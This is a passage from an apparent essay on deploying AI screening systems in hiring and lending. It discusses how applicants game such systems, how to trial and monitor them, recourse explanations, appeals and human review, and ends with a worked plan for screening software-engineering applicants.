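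A realistic trial gives people the same notice they will get later and a real incentive to adapt. The Kenya experiment comes closest, because people who saw the rule could earn money by responding to it.

Even a fairly small trial can detect a moderate change in how people present themselves. By a standard calculation, an employer needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the size Goergen and colleagues found in their representative sample. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600 in each group. A difference in averages doesn't show whether the answers still predict good work, though. The employer has to wait for performance data to find that out.

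A deployer that can't run a trial could instead measure people's costs and understanding, as Jagadeesan and colleagues propose, and use these measurements to calculate a cutoff before applying any rule to real applicants. This is quicker but riskier, since the estimate based on measured costs in Kenya greatly overstated how much gaming would damage the standard rule.

Monitoring has to continue after launch, because applicants may take months to learn what works. If test scores rise and new employees also perform better, applicants may be improving. If only scores rise, applicants are probably gaming the test, unless the notice has changed who applies. The employer can better distinguish these explanations if it also tracks the performance of a few randomly chosen applicants whom the rule would have rejected.

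A lack of clustering just above a cutoff is weak evidence that nobody is gaming the system. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe research on Yelp, a review site that rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star. Restaurants have a reason to post fake reviews that lift them past a rounding point, but the research found no significant jump there.

### Telling people what counts

An employer can use the notice about its AI to correct applicants' mistaken beliefs about it. For example, the notice can say that the employer wants warm, perceptive social workers. This gives good candidates no reason to hide those qualities, and it doesn't reveal how the AI weighs applicants' qualities.

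People may also need to know how strictly the system applies its rules. Irlenbusch describes research by Strobel in which automated decisions about bonuses could harm performance, because workers misjudged how the system's rigidity affected the standard they had to reach. A worker used to a manager who gives the bonus for a near miss needs to know that the software won't.

Giving reasons after a refusal is harder, because applicants may follow the advice without becoming better candidates. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people act on such advice. In its example, an employer's model favours software engineers who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub. A rejected applicant could study for the degree or install a tool that posts trivial changes to GitHub every day. If many applicants install the tool,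 activity on GitHub stops indicating skill. The employer then retrains its model, and the new model again rejects the people who followed the advice.

König and colleagues simulated this with real data on college students' grades. After retraining, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. Advice aimed at making people better qualified kept working in every setting they tried. They had deliberately made gaming easier than improving, so the 80% drop isn't an estimate of the typical effect.

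Even advice to improve can fail. In another of their examples, the employer accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It accepts people with degrees, 55% of whom are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor any GitHub activity and advises them to get a degree, but only 18% of them become qualified by doing so. Once people who followed this advice make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43% of people with degrees are qualified. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one before the advice.

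König and colleagues show that advice stays valid if both the advice and the model ignore the consequences of skill, such as GitHub activity, but the model may then be much less accurate. They also show that, under several common conditions, advice to improve stays valid without this loss of accuracy.

An employer can't solve the problem by using GitHub activity in its model and leaving it out of its explanations, because rejected applicants would then get a false account of the decision. American lenders that did the equivalent could be breaking the law. A deployer that would be embarrassed to tell people to change a feature has a good reason not to use it.

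### Appeals, human review and control

An appeal lets an applicant correct mistakes that the deployer can't see, such as another person's debt on her record. The deployer also learns where its data are wrong. Few experiments have tested appeals against AI decisions, and Irlenbusch lists procedures for contesting such decisions among the subjects that need more research.

In the credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, people who saw the data but not the rule were better at spotting wrong decisions, so a rejected applicant may benefit most from an appeal form that plainly lists the facts the lender holds about her. The lender should also ask for evidence, since some people will dispute facts that are true.

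Human review can make decisions worse. Irlenbusch describes a 2026 field experiment by Awuah and colleagues on choosing teachers in Ghana. Full automation did better than people assisted by the AI, because the human evaluators ignored its recommendations and went back to their own inconsistent grading. In research by Kim and colleagues, managers overrode an algorithm to pursue other aims, such as acting on their prior beliefs, and lost some of its accuracy. Reviewers can also trust an algorithm too much. Chevrier and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow bad advice from an algorithm than from a human.

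Human review can help when the reviewer knows something useful. Irlenbusch, Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that people improved loan evaluations when they managed to correct an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to check them against. So a loan officer who sees only the AI's score and the form it used probably can't improve the decision, but may be able to after phoning the applicant's employer.

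Accuracy also depends on who decides which cases a human sees. In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people and an AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass on. When people chose, they did poorly because they couldn't tell which cases were hard for them. A deployer could therefore send the cases the AI is least certain about to a human reviewer. Applicants whom the AI confidently misjudged would still need a right to appeal.

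Giving people more control can also win their trust, as Dietvorst and colleagues found when they let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Later research reported by Irlenbusch partly supports this. Bianchi and Brière found that automated investment advice worked best when investors were free to ignore it, because this kept them engaged. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that feedback about an AI's performance made people rely on it more but rarely removed their wish for personal control.

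These people were using an AI's advice, whereas an applicant can't adjust her own score without making it meaningless. But she can have some control over what goes into the score, for example by correcting her records or choosing when to take a test and which work sample to submit. It is an open question whether that would make her trust the result as much.

### A plan for one hiring screen

Suppose a software company expects 1,000 applications for 20 jobs and wants an AI to choose 100 people to interview.

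A company hiring software engineers could ask applicants to find and fix a fault in a short program, under supervision, and explain what went wrong. It would ignore GitHub activity and résumé style, which people can change without becoming better engineers. Preparing for the task teaches something useful for the job. But if the task takes an hour and 1,000 people apply, they spend 1,000 hours on it in total, and 980 of them get no job. The company could shorten the task, but that would make it a less reliable measure of skill and easier to pass by luck.

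Some applicants will exaggerate their qualifications. The company can't fine them, so the worst they face is losing the job. Under the audit formula, it must then check everyone who could gain from exaggerating. It can keep this affordable by checking only the 100 people it has chosen to interview, before the interviews begin. If it finds a false claim, it can give that interview to the next person on the list. Checking after the interviews would be cheaper still, but liars would already have taken interview places from honest applicants.

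Ideally, the company would test the notice by telling only half of the applicants about the AI. The law in some places forbids this, so the company tells everyone about the AI and shows the marking criteria to a random half. With 500 people in each group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between the groups' average scores. Applicants who see the criteria may have an unfair advantage, so the company ranks the two groups separately and interviews 50 people from each.

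The company can't tell from the scores alone whether the task still identifies good engineers. Twenty new employees are far too few to check, because a true correlation of 0.4 between task scores and job performance could easily appear as anything from 0 to 0.7. The company can learn more quickly from the interviews, as long as the interviewers don't know the AI's scores. It could also give 10 of the 100 interview places to randomly chosen applicants the AI would have rejected. That would reveal some of the AI's mistakes, but 10 applicants with higher scores would lose their interviews.

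Rejected applicants get a specific reason, such as "your fix worked, but you didn't explain what caused the fault." This helps applicants who want to improve, but it also helps people memorise the kind of explanation that scores well, so the company changes the task regularly. The changes make scores from different months harder to compare, which weakens the monitoring.

Finally, applicants can ask a person to review their case. The reviewer can correct a clear error, such as a lost connection or a working solution that the AI marked as broken, but doesn't regrade the whole application. This limits the inconsistency that Awuah and colleagues saw in Ghana, but it will disappoint applicants who want someone to consider their whole history. If the company gives reviewers more freedom, it should record every decision they change and compare how those applicants do at interview, to see whether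 the fuller review that applicants value most picks weaker engineers.
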